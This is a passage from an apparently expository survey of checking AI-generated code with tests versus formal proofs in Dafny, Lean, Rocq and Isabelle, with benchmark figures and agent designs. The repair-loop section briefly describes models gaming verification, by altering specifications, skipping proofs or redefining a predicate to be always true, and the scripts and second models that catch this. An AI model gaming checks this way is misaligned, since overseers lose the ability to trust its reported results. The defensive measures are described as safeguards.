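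Statements that begin with "for every" are a common reason that a solver fails to prove a true condition. They cover infinitely many values, so the solver has to choose which ones to try, usually by matching patterns called triggers. In a specification by Zhao and colleagues, the statement that a sequence s is sorted has the trigger s[i], s[j], so the solver applies the statement to pairs of elements that already occur in the problem. If the useful pair never occurs, the proof may fail. The programmer can often fix this by adding an `assert`, an intermediate claim that mentions the missing elements. Statements with "for every" also make it harder to distinguish refuted conditions from unknown ones, because the solver may find a likely counterexample without being able to confirm it. The verifier then reports only that it could not prove the condition.

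### Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces the design of proof assistants to LCF, a 1970s system in which a small kernel checked every step of a proof. Rocq, known until recently as Coq, dates from 1984 and Isabelle from 1986, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users maintain mathlib, a shared mathematics library that had over two million lines by 2025.

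In Lean and Rocq, programs, specifications and proofs are all expressions in one language, and every expression has a type. A program might have the type "function from lists of integers to integers". A logical statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof of a statement, the kernel checks that the proof has that statement as its type. Isabelle's most widely used logic, higher-order logic, also represents programs and statements as expressions, but Isabelle does not normally store proofs that way. It has a protected data type for theorems, and only the kernel can create a member of that type, by applying the rules of the logic.

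Programs in these systems are usually recursive functions. A version of the running example in Lean could take the first element x and the list of remaining elements separately, so that an empty input is impossible:

```lean
def largest (x : Int) : List Int → Int
  | []      => x
  | y :: ys => largest (if y > x then y else x) ys

theorem le_largest (x : Int) (ys : List Int) :
    x ≤ largest x ys := by
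  induction ys generalizing x with
  | nil => simp [largest]
  | cons y ys ih =>
    simp only [largest]
    split
    · have h := ih y
      omega
    · exact ih x
```

The theorem states part of the specification, that the result is at least as large as the first element. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build the proof step by step. Lean keeps a proof state, which consists of the goal still to prove and the facts available for proving it. The tactic `induction` splits the goal into one case for the empty list and one for a list that begins with y. In the second case, the proof may assume that the theorem holds for the shorter list ys, whatever the value of x. The tactic `split` then separates the case y > x from the case y ≤ x. When y > x, the assumption gives y ≤ largest y ys, and `omega`, which solves problems in integer arithmetic, combines these two facts to prove the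 goal. The induction serves the same purpose as the invariant in Dafny.

For the candidate that starts from 0, a proof that the result is always an element of the list could begin with a one-element list, [x]. After unfolding the definition and splitting the cases, Lean leaves one goal that no tactic can close. It requires showing that 0 is in [x], given that x > 0 is false. This is impossible when x is negative, so the remaining goal shows where the program fails.

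Tactics can be complicated programs, and some pass some goals to automatic solvers. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) mentions Sledgehammer for Isabelle, CoqHammer for Rocq and Lean-auto for Lean. A bug in a tactic normally can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic builds. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with Dafny, where the user has to trust the whole SMT solver, a massive program with a known history of bugs. Kernels have had bugs too, but they are small enough for experts to examine closely.

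Proof assistants can also handle loops and assignments. *Hoare Logic, Part I* defines a small language with loops inside Rocq and proves each of Hoare's rules as a theorem about it. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) does something similar in Isabelle, where a user can prove a triple by calculating a weakest precondition. In Dafny, by contrast, the rules for generating conditions are part of the verifier's code, so the user has to trust them.

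### Getting the program out

A function written in a proof assistant usually has to become part of ordinary software before anyone can use it. Rocq typically does this by extraction, which translates the functions into a language such as OCaml, Rust or C++ and discards the proofs, since they have no effect on what the program computes. Isabelle has a similar code generator, and Dafny also translates its programs into other languages. Lean can compile its own programs. Verus programs are already written in Rust, so they need only the ordinary compiler.

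Fang and Xiong had an AI agent write an interpreter for a set of 47 processor instructions in this way. The agent produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, of which 922 were specifications and proofs. The tool Crane extracted the program as 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 lines of unverified C++ for input, output and other contact with the outside world. Fang and Xiong assume that Crane is correct.

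The translation can also change the type of number a program uses. The Rocq proofs concern integers of any size, but the C++ program stores each integer in 64 bits. This is harmless for `largest` as long as the inputs fit, because the function only compares numbers. A program that added the numbers could exceed the 64-bit limit even if its Rocq proof was valid. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* recommends reducing the need for trust by using a compiler that has itself been proved correct.

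### What a language model has to write

Zhao and colleagues show how much the proof material differs between systems. They wrote one specification for each of 77 textbook algorithms and expressed it in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Their worked example is a linear search through a sorted sequence that returns the position of the first element at least as large as a target. The table lists what each version contains besides the specification and executable code, and the kind of feedback a model gets when a proof fails.

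| System | Proof material in the linear search | Typical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Three invariants and one assertion | The line with the condition that the solver could not prove, or a timeout |
| Verus | Six invariants, a variant, and a proof block that converts machine integers into mathematical ones | The same, plus Rust's syntax and type errors |
| Lean | A variant, and tactic scripts inside a recursive function that returns its result together with a proof | The open goal and the available facts, or an error such as an unknown lemma name |

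Harder programs also need lemmas or ghost state. A lemma is a statement that the model writes and proves separately so that the main proof can use it. Ghost state consists of variables that are used only in the proof and that the compiler removes. For example, a graph search may need a ghost variable that records which nodes the program has visited, because the invariant has to refer to them.

Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes this familiar idea precise. It compares verifiers, which check a given statement about a program, with analysers, which have to produce a statement themselves. It proves that when the set of possible statements is infinite, there is no general way to turn a verifier into an equally powerful analyser. A language model that writes invariants does the analyser's job,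 but it can guess, and the verifier will reject the bad guesses.

A prover's feedback affects how well a model can repair a failed attempt. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash 15 chances to revise its work, its syntax and type errors in Dafny mostly disappeared within a few rounds, leaving it free to work on the logic. In Verus, those errors persisted throughout. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas and had trouble applying real ones.

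Fang and Xiong, in contrast, conclude that a system like Rocq suits a model better than one like Dafny. They repeated their interpreter experiment with Dafny in place of Rocq. The Rocq run finished within its 30-minute limit. In Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines but never got them all through the verifier. The solver kept timing out without indicating what was wrong, so the agent tried one variation after another, whereas the Rocq proof state showed it which goal was still open. This difference in feedback plausibly explains the result, but there was only one run with each system, and the agent wrote its own specifications, so the two proofs may not have been equally difficult. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where the specifications matched, all seven models did better in Dafny than in Lean. Lean also reports its open goals, which helps, but not enough to make up for having to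 write much more of the proof.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can do without the invariants and tactics and simply decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Returning the largest element of every non-empty array is a property of this kind.

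Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as a procedure that always terminates and answers either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if its "true" answers are always right. They state that a sound verifier can prove every true statement only if each statement it handles is true of all programs or of none. So no automatic checker can be sound, always terminate and accept every correct program.

The running example shows why. For any program X that needs no input, we can write a new program that takes an array of length n and runs X for n steps. If X has finished by then, the new program returns the largest element plus 1, which is wrong. Otherwise it returns the largest element. If X finishes in 1,000 steps, the new program gives wrong answers on every array of 1,000 or more elements. If X never finishes, the new program is correct on all arrays. A checker with all three qualities could therefore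 determine whether X ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every X.

Allowing the checker to run forever would not help. One could run it on the new program while running X, and either X would finish or the checker would accept, which would also solve the halting problem. Any sound checker must therefore fail to accept some correct programs, however long it runs.

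Checking a finished proof is a much easier problem. A proof is finite, so a kernel can check it step by step and give a definite answer. But some correct programs have no proof. If they all had one, software could list every possible proof and check each until it found the right one, which would again give a checker that accepts every correct program. Programs like the one built from X are contrived, though. In practice, when a prover rejects a correct program, the reason is much more likely to be a missing invariant, an unfinished proof or a solver timeout.

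## What tests miss and what provers reject

Tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs (false accepts). For example, the candidate that starts from 0 passes when the only test is [3, 7, 2]. Provers err mostly by rejecting correct programs (false rejects), as Dafny does when an invariant is missing. After a false reject, a system that can generate thousands of candidates usually only has to try again. A false accept is worse because the system can't recognise it.

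### How many of the survivors are correct

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's samples for some task are correct, and that a wrong sample passes the tests with probability f. Assume for now that correct samples always pass. Of N samples, about Np correct ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones survive, so the share of survivors that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a fraction p = 0.001 of a million samples are correct, and a fraction f = 0.006 of the wrong ones pass the tests, then all 1,000 correct programs pass, along with 5,994 of the 999,000 wrong ones. (This f is probably close to AlphaCode's, since 0.73% of its samples passed the example tests.) About 14% of the roughly 7,000 programs that pass are correct, so ten random picks from them would include a correct program 79% of the time.

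On a harder problem, p might be 0.00001. The tests are as strict as before, but only 10 of the roughly 6,000 surviving programs are correct, or under 0.2%. Ten random picks then include a correct one less than 2% of the time.

PraPR is a program repair tool that does not use a language model. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers collected 1,988 PraPR repairs that passed all the tests and labelled only 83 of them correct.

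### Why more samples and majority choice don't fix this

Doubling the number of samples doubles both the correct and the wrong survivors, so the share stays at 14%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits one randomly chosen survivor. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a sample passes, the system succeeds with probability

[p / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

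The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate cannot exceed p/s. In the first example, the success rate is 7% with 100 samples and 14% with either 1,000 or a million.

Choosing from the largest cluster can beat this ceiling, unless too many wrong programs share a mistake. In the first example, if 17% of the wrong survivors share a mistake, they outnumber the 1,000 correct programs. In the second, eleven programs with the same mistake outnumber the ten correct ones. Drawing more samples only makes it more likely that the model's most common answer is chosen, whether or not it is right.

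Iyengar illustrates this with competition mathematics. Majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, levelled off near 43%, although at least one of the model's many answers was right on 98% of the problems. Asking other models to judge the answers may not help much either. On a related set of problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

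### Auditing the test suites

The same problem affects benchmarks, which use tests to decide whether a system has solved a task. For each of three benchmarks, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem by hand. On APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, 60% of these programs were wrong. On HumanEval the figure was 30%, and on the original version of CodeContests it was 62%.

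They then added tests to CodeContests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output on it. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests, and the share of wrong programs fell to 4%. That is only two programs out of 50, so the true figure is uncertain. Another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's time limit.

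These percentages give the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of *wrong* programs that pass. In the example with p = 0.001, f is 0.6%, yet 86% of the programs that pass are wrong. If half of all samples were correct, only 0.6% of the programs that passed the same tests would be wrong. The audit figures therefore depend on the model and the number of samples as well as on the tests. Li and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for HumanEval but a million for CodeContests, and drawing more samples gives wrong programs more chances to pass on problems that the model can't really solve.

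Measuring f requires programs already known to be wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) evaluated a new set of tests by sampling 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions per problem, 1.72 million in all, and counting how many of each kind passed. This required over 300 million program runs.

### EvalPlus

HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT first wrote about 30 inputs per problem, and EvalPlus then altered them to produce about a thousand more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

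One of the programs they caught was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order on the original tests.

GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 problems. By the published percentages, 145 passed the original tests but only 125 passed the extended ones. So 20 of the 145 passing programs, or 14%, were wrong, which is the kind of figure Li and colleagues reported. But 20 of the 39 wrong programs had passed the original tests, so f was about 51%.

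The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also built a reduced set of about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because they had exposed wrong programs by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, compared with 76.2% on the full set and 88.4% on the original.

They also found errors in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One was supposed to validate dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. If the expected outputs come from a program like that, a correct candidate will fail, so tests can produce false rejects too. Wherever p stands for correct programs that pass in the formulas above, it therefore needs to be multiplied by the chance that a correct program passes.

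### The limits of resampling

A simple way to use tests is to generate programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one this way. They had models generate programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests, then checked the passing programs with the EvalPlus tests. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model at the time, however many programs they generated.

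Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, for 17 models on HumanEval. It rose almost in step with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because strong models avoid the obvious mistakes and make ones that are harder to catch. A weak model's passing programs can still be wrong more often, because it writes so few correct programs. Suppose that on a hard task the weak model has p = 0.01 and f = 0.015, where p is the share of its programs that are correct, while the strong one has p = 0.6 and f = 0.31. Then 60% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 17% of the strong model's.

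Resampling also becomes riskier with each failed attempt. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They treated 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. Wrong programs passed the tests a quarter of the time. With these values, the first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the first two attempts fail the tests, the task is almost certainly hard, and the third attempt has a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes.

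If a false accept does as much harm as a correct program does good, it is therefore better to give up after two attempts, even if generating programs is free. In experiments with real samples, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tried. If the harm is great enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

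### Wrong patches in real software

HumanEval problems are short, self-contained functions. SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary programming work, with 500 real bug reports and change requests from Python projects. For each one, a system writes a set of changes to the project's code, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

These tests can also miss errors. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a wrong patch for Django, a framework for building websites, that passes all the developers' tests. The patch changes how a function escapes special characters. The tests check the function's output but not the code elsewhere in Django that processes web addresses and depends on that output.

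Several groups have tried to find out how common such patches are:

- A study called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues review, examined 877 passing patches from three systems. Simply running all of each project's existing tests showed that 68 were wrong. Newly generated tests found that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix.
- *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 tasks whose original tests were too weak. Of 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 failed.
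- *SWE-ABS* (2026) used deliberately wrong patches to find weaknesses in the tests and then wrote new tests to catch them. By Wu and colleagues' count, 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches failed.
- Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had language models look for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the developers' fix. This cut its score from 85.0% to 58.2%, so the audit overturned about 32% of the passing patches.

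The percentages are hard to compare because the patches and the checks differ. They may also be too high, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, they could not tell what the right behaviour was.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports a similar check on SWE-ABS, limited to Django. Of 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected, 8 were correct. In seven of the eight, the test required a detail of the official fix that was not in the bug report, such as the wording of a message. Of 30 patches that the tests had accepted, 3 were wrong. So most of the rejections were justified, but the stricter tests added false rejects without eliminating false accepts.

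In everyday use, a system usually has to write its own tests. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests failed the benchmark's tests, as did 58 of the 176 from GPT-4o. When the models could revise their patches using the results of their own tests, more patches passed, but the share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 22% to 25% for Claude and from 33% to 36% for GPT-4o. Model-written tests can also be much too strict. One attempt to use them as a filter discarded four fifths of the patches that would have passed the benchmark, and fewer than half of the patches it kept were correct.

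### Selection by a prover

For a sound prover, f is zero relative to the specification and every survivor is correct, although the specification itself may be wrong. But the model also has to supply a proof. Let q be the chance that it supplies one the prover accepts, given that the program is correct. Each try then succeeds with probability pq, and the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

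1 − (1 − pq)^k.

Suppose half the programs are correct but only one in a hundred of those comes with a valid proof, so p = 0.5 and q = 0.01. A single try succeeds 0.5% of the time. In 500 tries, an average of 250 programs are correct, and the prover rejects all but two or three of them. The system still returns a correct program with probability 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

Tests would be the more practical choice when half of the samples are correct (p = 0.5) and 0.6% of incorrect programs pass the tests (f = 0.006). The first program to pass is then correct 99.4% of the time, and the system needs only about two samples to find one. The prover is more useful on harder problems. With p = 0.001 and a million samples, a random program that passes the tests is correct 14% of the time, while the prover almost certainly accepts at least one program. With p = 0.00001, a random program that passes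 the tests is correct less than 0.2% of the time, and the prover has about a 10% chance of accepting a program. In the other 90% of cases the prover-based system returns nothing, but the user knows that it has failed.

These figures are too favorable to the prover because they keep q at 0.01. Harder programs usually need harder proofs, and every try includes the work of writing one. The tries are also not fully independent. If a proof depends on an invariant the model never generates, q is zero for that task and more tries will not help. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejects as the lesser problem because one can keep sampling. They acknowledge that a prover might reject every correct program a model writes, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

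Once the prover accepts a program, the system can stop and return it. A second accepted program might be faster or easier to read, but not more correct. If success means an accepted program, then 1@k equals pass@k, and there is no gap between generating a correct program and selecting it. That gap kept AlphaCode and o1-ioi from submitting many of the correct programs they had generated.

A system that relies on tests can also stop at the first program that passes. In simulations based on CodeContests, Iyengar found that this saved between 5% and 25% of the sampling budget with almost no effect on the success rate. But the program it returns is no more likely to be correct than any other that passes the tests.

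### Agreement on samples and proved equivalence

Sometimes a second program is available for comparison, such as an older version or a slow but simple solution. One can run both programs on many inputs and check that their outputs match, or prove that the outputs match on every input.

Agreement on sample inputs is evidence that two programs are equivalent, but its strength depends on how the inputs are chosen. Consider comparing the candidate that starts from 0 with a program that sorts the array and returns its last element, using random arrays in which each number is equally likely to be negative or not. The two programs differ only when every number is negative. For arrays of length 10, this happens once in 1,024 arrays on average, so a test of 1,000 arrays has a 62% chance of revealing the difference. For arrays of length 30, it happens about once in a billion. Including arrays of length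 1 would reveal the mistake almost immediately.

A proof that two programs are equivalent covers every possible input, not just those chosen for tests. Stanford's *VeriBench*, a set of tasks for translating Python programs into Lean with specifications and proofs, includes a binary search written both recursively and with a loop. The task has a few unit tests and a theorem that the two versions return the same result for every array and target. Another task concerns a function that copies one array into another and must refuse if the source is too long. A version that never refuses passes all the unit tests but fails the theorem that a copy succeeds only if the source is no longer than the destination.

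Equivalence guarantees only that two programs are both right or both wrong. For example, one could easily prove that two largest-element programs are equivalent when both start from 0, even though both give the wrong answer if every element is negative.

Even a proof-based system may have to rely on testing with sample inputs. Ma and colleagues built formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the projects are in Python and the tools could only verify code written in their own languages. To check that each verified program matched the original Python function, they ran a plain Python version of the program and the original function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For two of the three tools, a language model had to translate the verified program into Python, so the verified program itself never ran. The proof covers every input the specification allows,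 but only for the verified version.

### The two checks side by side

| | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | Test inputs, with expected outputs or a reference program | A formal specification, and a new proof for each candidate |
| False accepts | A wrong program passes with probability f, which ranged from 1.5% to 31% on HumanEval in Iyengar's measurements | None relative to the specification, if the prover is sound |
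| False rejects | Few if the tests are right, but more if they require incidental details | Every correct program without an accepted proof, a share of 1 − q |
| Effect of more samples | Success with one random survivor levels off at p / (p + (1 − p)f) | Success approaches 100% if pq is above zero and the tries are independent |
| Cost per check | One program run per test, or about 200 runs per program in *CodeContests+* | Generating the proof, then running a solver or kernel, with a risk of timeouts |
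| What acceptance means | The program gave the expected outputs on the inputs tried | The program meets the specification on every input that satisfies the precondition |

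## Generating code and proof together, with repair from the prover's messages

A proof-based system cannot use even a correct program until the model also supplies a proof that the prover accepts. The simplest way to get one is to draw new samples until one passes, but this ignores the prover's messages about failed attempts. Most systems use a loop like the one Bursuc and colleagues describe, in which the model uses these messages to revise its program and proof until the prover accepts them or the budget runs out. The specification stays fixed, and a script rejects any file in which the model has altered it or skipped a proof.

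A repair round consists of one revision and a new check. The prover's message shows which line failed, but not whether the program or the proof is wrong. For example, the largest-element candidate starts from 0, so Dafny rejects the invariant that the current maximum is in the array. The model may weaken the invariant, but then the postcondition fails. The file passes if the model instead changes the starting value to a[0].

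*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for Dafny. In each round the model receives its full previous attempt and notes on lessons from earlier rounds. A script checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause remains, and a second model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true. On 250 contest problems with Dafny specifications, a single attempt by GPT-5.5 produced a verified program for 11.6%, while AxDafny reached 56.4% with up to 20 attempts. On the 50 hardest problems, AxDafny reached 28%, compared with 4% for a single attempt.

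This comparison mixes the effect of the prover's messages with the effect of having 20 tries. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects for one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found that repair did no better than parallel sampling at equal cost.

### Planning the program with its proof in mind

Many systems write the program first and look for a proof afterwards. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *P³* that this often leaves the model with a program that is needlessly hard to verify. As an example, they compare two correct Lean programs that find the largest element of a list.

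The first uses recursion. The largest element of a one-element list is that element, and for a longer list it is the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest. The proof has the same two cases, and in the second we can assume that the specification holds for the shorter list.

The second program carries a running maximum through the list with the library function `foldl`. It is shorter, but its proof needs a more general lemma: for every starting value m and every list ys, the result is an element of the list m followed by ys and is at least as large as everything in it. The specification has no starting value, so a model that has chosen this program has to discover the lemma after its first proofs fail, or start again with a different program.

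P³ is an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly. It drafts several plans before writing any Lean. Each plan states how the program divides up the problem, which library functions it uses, what invariant or induction the proof needs, and which extra lemmas it requires. The agent discards incoherent plans and picks the one that seems to need the least proof work. It then repairs small errors in place, but returns to planning if the proof needs an invariant or lemma that the plan lacks.

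The researchers tested four models on three Lean benchmarks. They compared P³ with a plain agent that had the same Lean tools and with an agent told to write the program first. P³ solved the most tasks in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, beating the better of the two agents by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. To check whether any kind of planning would have helped as much, they also had Claude Opus 4.7 plan the program but forbade it to think ahead about the proof. Planning the program and proof together still did better, by 3.3 to 8.3 points. On Verina, a set of 189 introductory exercises, it solved 141 tasks instead of 132. Each configuration ran only once, so a difference of nine tasks could partly be luck, but a lead in every combination is harder to explain by luck.

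One task was deletion from a red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree. The program-first agent tried to delete the element by restructuring the tree and wrote 6,344 lines without finishing the proof. P³ compared restructuring with rebuilding the tree from the remaining elements, chose to rebuild, and finished in 1,105 lines.

However, rebuilding a whole tree to remove one element is slow, and a preference for easy proofs can produce impractical programs. Breen and colleagues translated AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original contest tests. Of these, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. This was partly because the translated code was slow, but the specifications also set no limit on running time. For the P³ experiments, Li and colleagues added a plain-language instruction to each task about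 the expected algorithm or speed, and counted a solution only if it complied.

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) also lets the code, invariants and proofs change together. It combines the two kinds of prover, using an SMT solver on the verification conditions alongside interactive proofs in Lean. It solved 74% of the tasks in Verina and 62% of those in Clever, another Lean benchmark, after the researchers rewrote both benchmarks for programs with loops and assignments.

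### Looking for counterexamples and splitting the theorem

An agent can use up its whole budget trying to prove a false claim. Testing the claim on a few random inputs first will often prevent this. For the candidate that starts from 0, one array of negative numbers is enough to expose the error.

Goedel-Code-Prover (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test before it attempts a proof. It receives a finished Lean program and a specification, and supplies only the proof. On 427 tasks from three benchmarks, random inputs produced counterexamples to 47 of the theorems, so the programs in those tasks did not meet their specifications.

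The system also tests the lemmas that its model proposes. To prove a difficult theorem, the model splits it into lemmas and writes a proof that the lemmas together imply the theorem. Lean checks this proof before the system has proved the lemmas. A false lemma can pass this check, since a false statement implies anything, and the system would then have to prove a lemma that can't be proved. Depending on the benchmark, random testing refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs.

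A split is useful only if the pieces are easier than the whole. Goedel-Code-Prover estimates the difficulty d(G) of a goal G by counting the logical and program operators in it. For lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, it combines the counts into

D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)),

which is a smoothed maximum, with T controlling the smoothing. The split then scores 1 − D/d(G), or 0 if that is negative, if Lean rejects the implication or if random testing refutes a lemma. In one example, the program finds the only number in a list that has no duplicate. The theorem has 18 operators, and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With little smoothing, D is close to 8 and the score is about 1 − 8/18 ≈ 0.56.

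On Verina, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the theorems when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split them first. The search with splitting had a larger budget, though, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Using the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained partly on Lean's proof-checking results, raised the share to 68.8%. That took 32 parallel runs per theorem, each with its own repair rounds, and a single run proved only 29.1%.

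### An agent with library search

Yao's 2026 MIT thesis measures how well a simple loop works with a capable model. It uses 423 Lean specifications from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. Of these, 62 concern arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography (the "bignum" tasks), 172 come from Verus programs, and 189 are the Verina tasks. Yao left out the parts that relied on automatic translation from informal text or on code collected from GitHub.

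Yao first ran the benchmark's original loop, which allows five attempts and gives the model no tools. Each attempt starts from a new prompt containing the specification, the last failed file and the error log. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks a year earlier.

Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation from one attempt to the next, and search mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, for useful lemmas. With ten model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3%, more than double its earlier score, while submitting fewer files to Lean than the original loop allowed. Yao made the three changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. But GPT-5.4 relied heavily on the search tool. Over ten calls it made about 17.5 searches and 3.5 submissions on average, since one call can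 include several searches. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about two searches and eight submissions, and solved 14.2%.

With 50 calls, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks, using an average of 52,000 tokens per task, counting each part of the conversation once. It solved 87.1% of the bignum tasks and over 96% of each of the other two groups. The same loop solved 57.0% with GPT-5.4-mini and 38.1% with Gemini 3 Flash, so a large budget did not make up for a weaker model.

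GPT-5.4 was already a mid-range model when the thesis appeared, and Yao concludes that these tasks can no longer distinguish the best systems. GPT-5.4's stated knowledge cutoff is August 2025, a month before the benchmark's release, but Yao notes that later training could still have included the tasks.

Progress on the bignum tasks was uneven. The agent had solved 20 of the 62 after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 50 after 35. Yao suggests that it may have kept its first strategy for too long and made progress only after it tried another.

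### Tree search against the plain agent

Tree search can help an agent that gets stuck on one strategy, because it keeps several partial attempts and repeatedly chooses one to extend. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) applies tree search to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof in Isabelle. A language model proposes the next proof steps, and fixed rules repair faulty ones. The search then continues from the partial proofs whose steps have the highest probability under the model. If it can't finish a proof, it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to automatic provers.

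Yao replaced the numerical ranking with a language model's judgement. A parent agent chooses the strategy and subagents try to carry it out. All their calls count towards the same limit of 50.

In Yao's first design, the tree branches on partial proofs. The parent agent starts several subagents with different advice, and each has up to five turns before returning a short summary of what it tried. The parent can adopt one of their partial proofs as the new starting point, or undo an earlier choice, and then starts new subagents. This design solved 67.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.4, far below the plain agent's 95.0%. New subagents didn't have the earlier search results, so they spent most of their turns looking up lemmas again and submitted only about one file each. When the parent could resume an old subagent, the score fell slightly, to 66.4%.

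The second design branches on whole conversations. The parent starts one subagent with up to ten turns, then either resumes it or starts another. In the initial version, each new subagent began with an empty history, and the system solved 81.8%. In the final version, new subagents could inherit an earlier conversation along with the parent's new advice. This roughly halved repeated searching and raised the solve rate to 88.2%.

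The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved at each budget.

| Model calls | Plain agent, all tasks | Partial-proof search, all tasks | Conversation search, all tasks | Plain agent, bignum | Conversation search, bignum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3 | 43.7 | 56.5 | 19.4 | 22.6 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |
| 30 | 89.6 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 51.6 |
| 40 | 92.9 | 62.2 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
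| 50 | 95.0 | 67.8 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 72.6 |

Across all tasks, the plain agent solved more at every budget. Conversation search was ahead only on the bignum tasks at 10 and 20 calls, where it solved two more at each budget. It also used fewer tokens per call on those tasks, so at equal token counts its lead lasted longer, up to about 120,000 tokens per task. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two were always within about two points of each other overall, and conversation search was slightly ahead at ten calls.

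According to the thesis's abstract, conversation search solves more tasks of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens. The tables support this for the bignum tasks but not for the other two groups. Yao explains that a parent agent helps when a task needs a change of strategy, but every intervention can interrupt a subagent that is making steady progress. GPT-5.4 evidently needed uninterrupted work more often.

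### A RISC-V interpreter in Rocq

The tasks in these benchmarks are mostly single functions, but Fang and Xiong's agent at Peking University wrote a complete program, an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, used about 21 million tokens, and nobody intervened after the start.

The agent first turns each instruction's description in the RISC-V manual into a plan. For example, JALR jumps to an address and saves the return address. Its plan requires that the destination register receive the current address plus 4, and that the new address be the sum of a register and an offset, with the last bit set to 0. It also requires that memory and all other registers stay the same, because otherwise an instruction could jump correctly but corrupt unrelated data. One part of the agent then writes the Rocq functions, and another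 writes the theorems and proofs.

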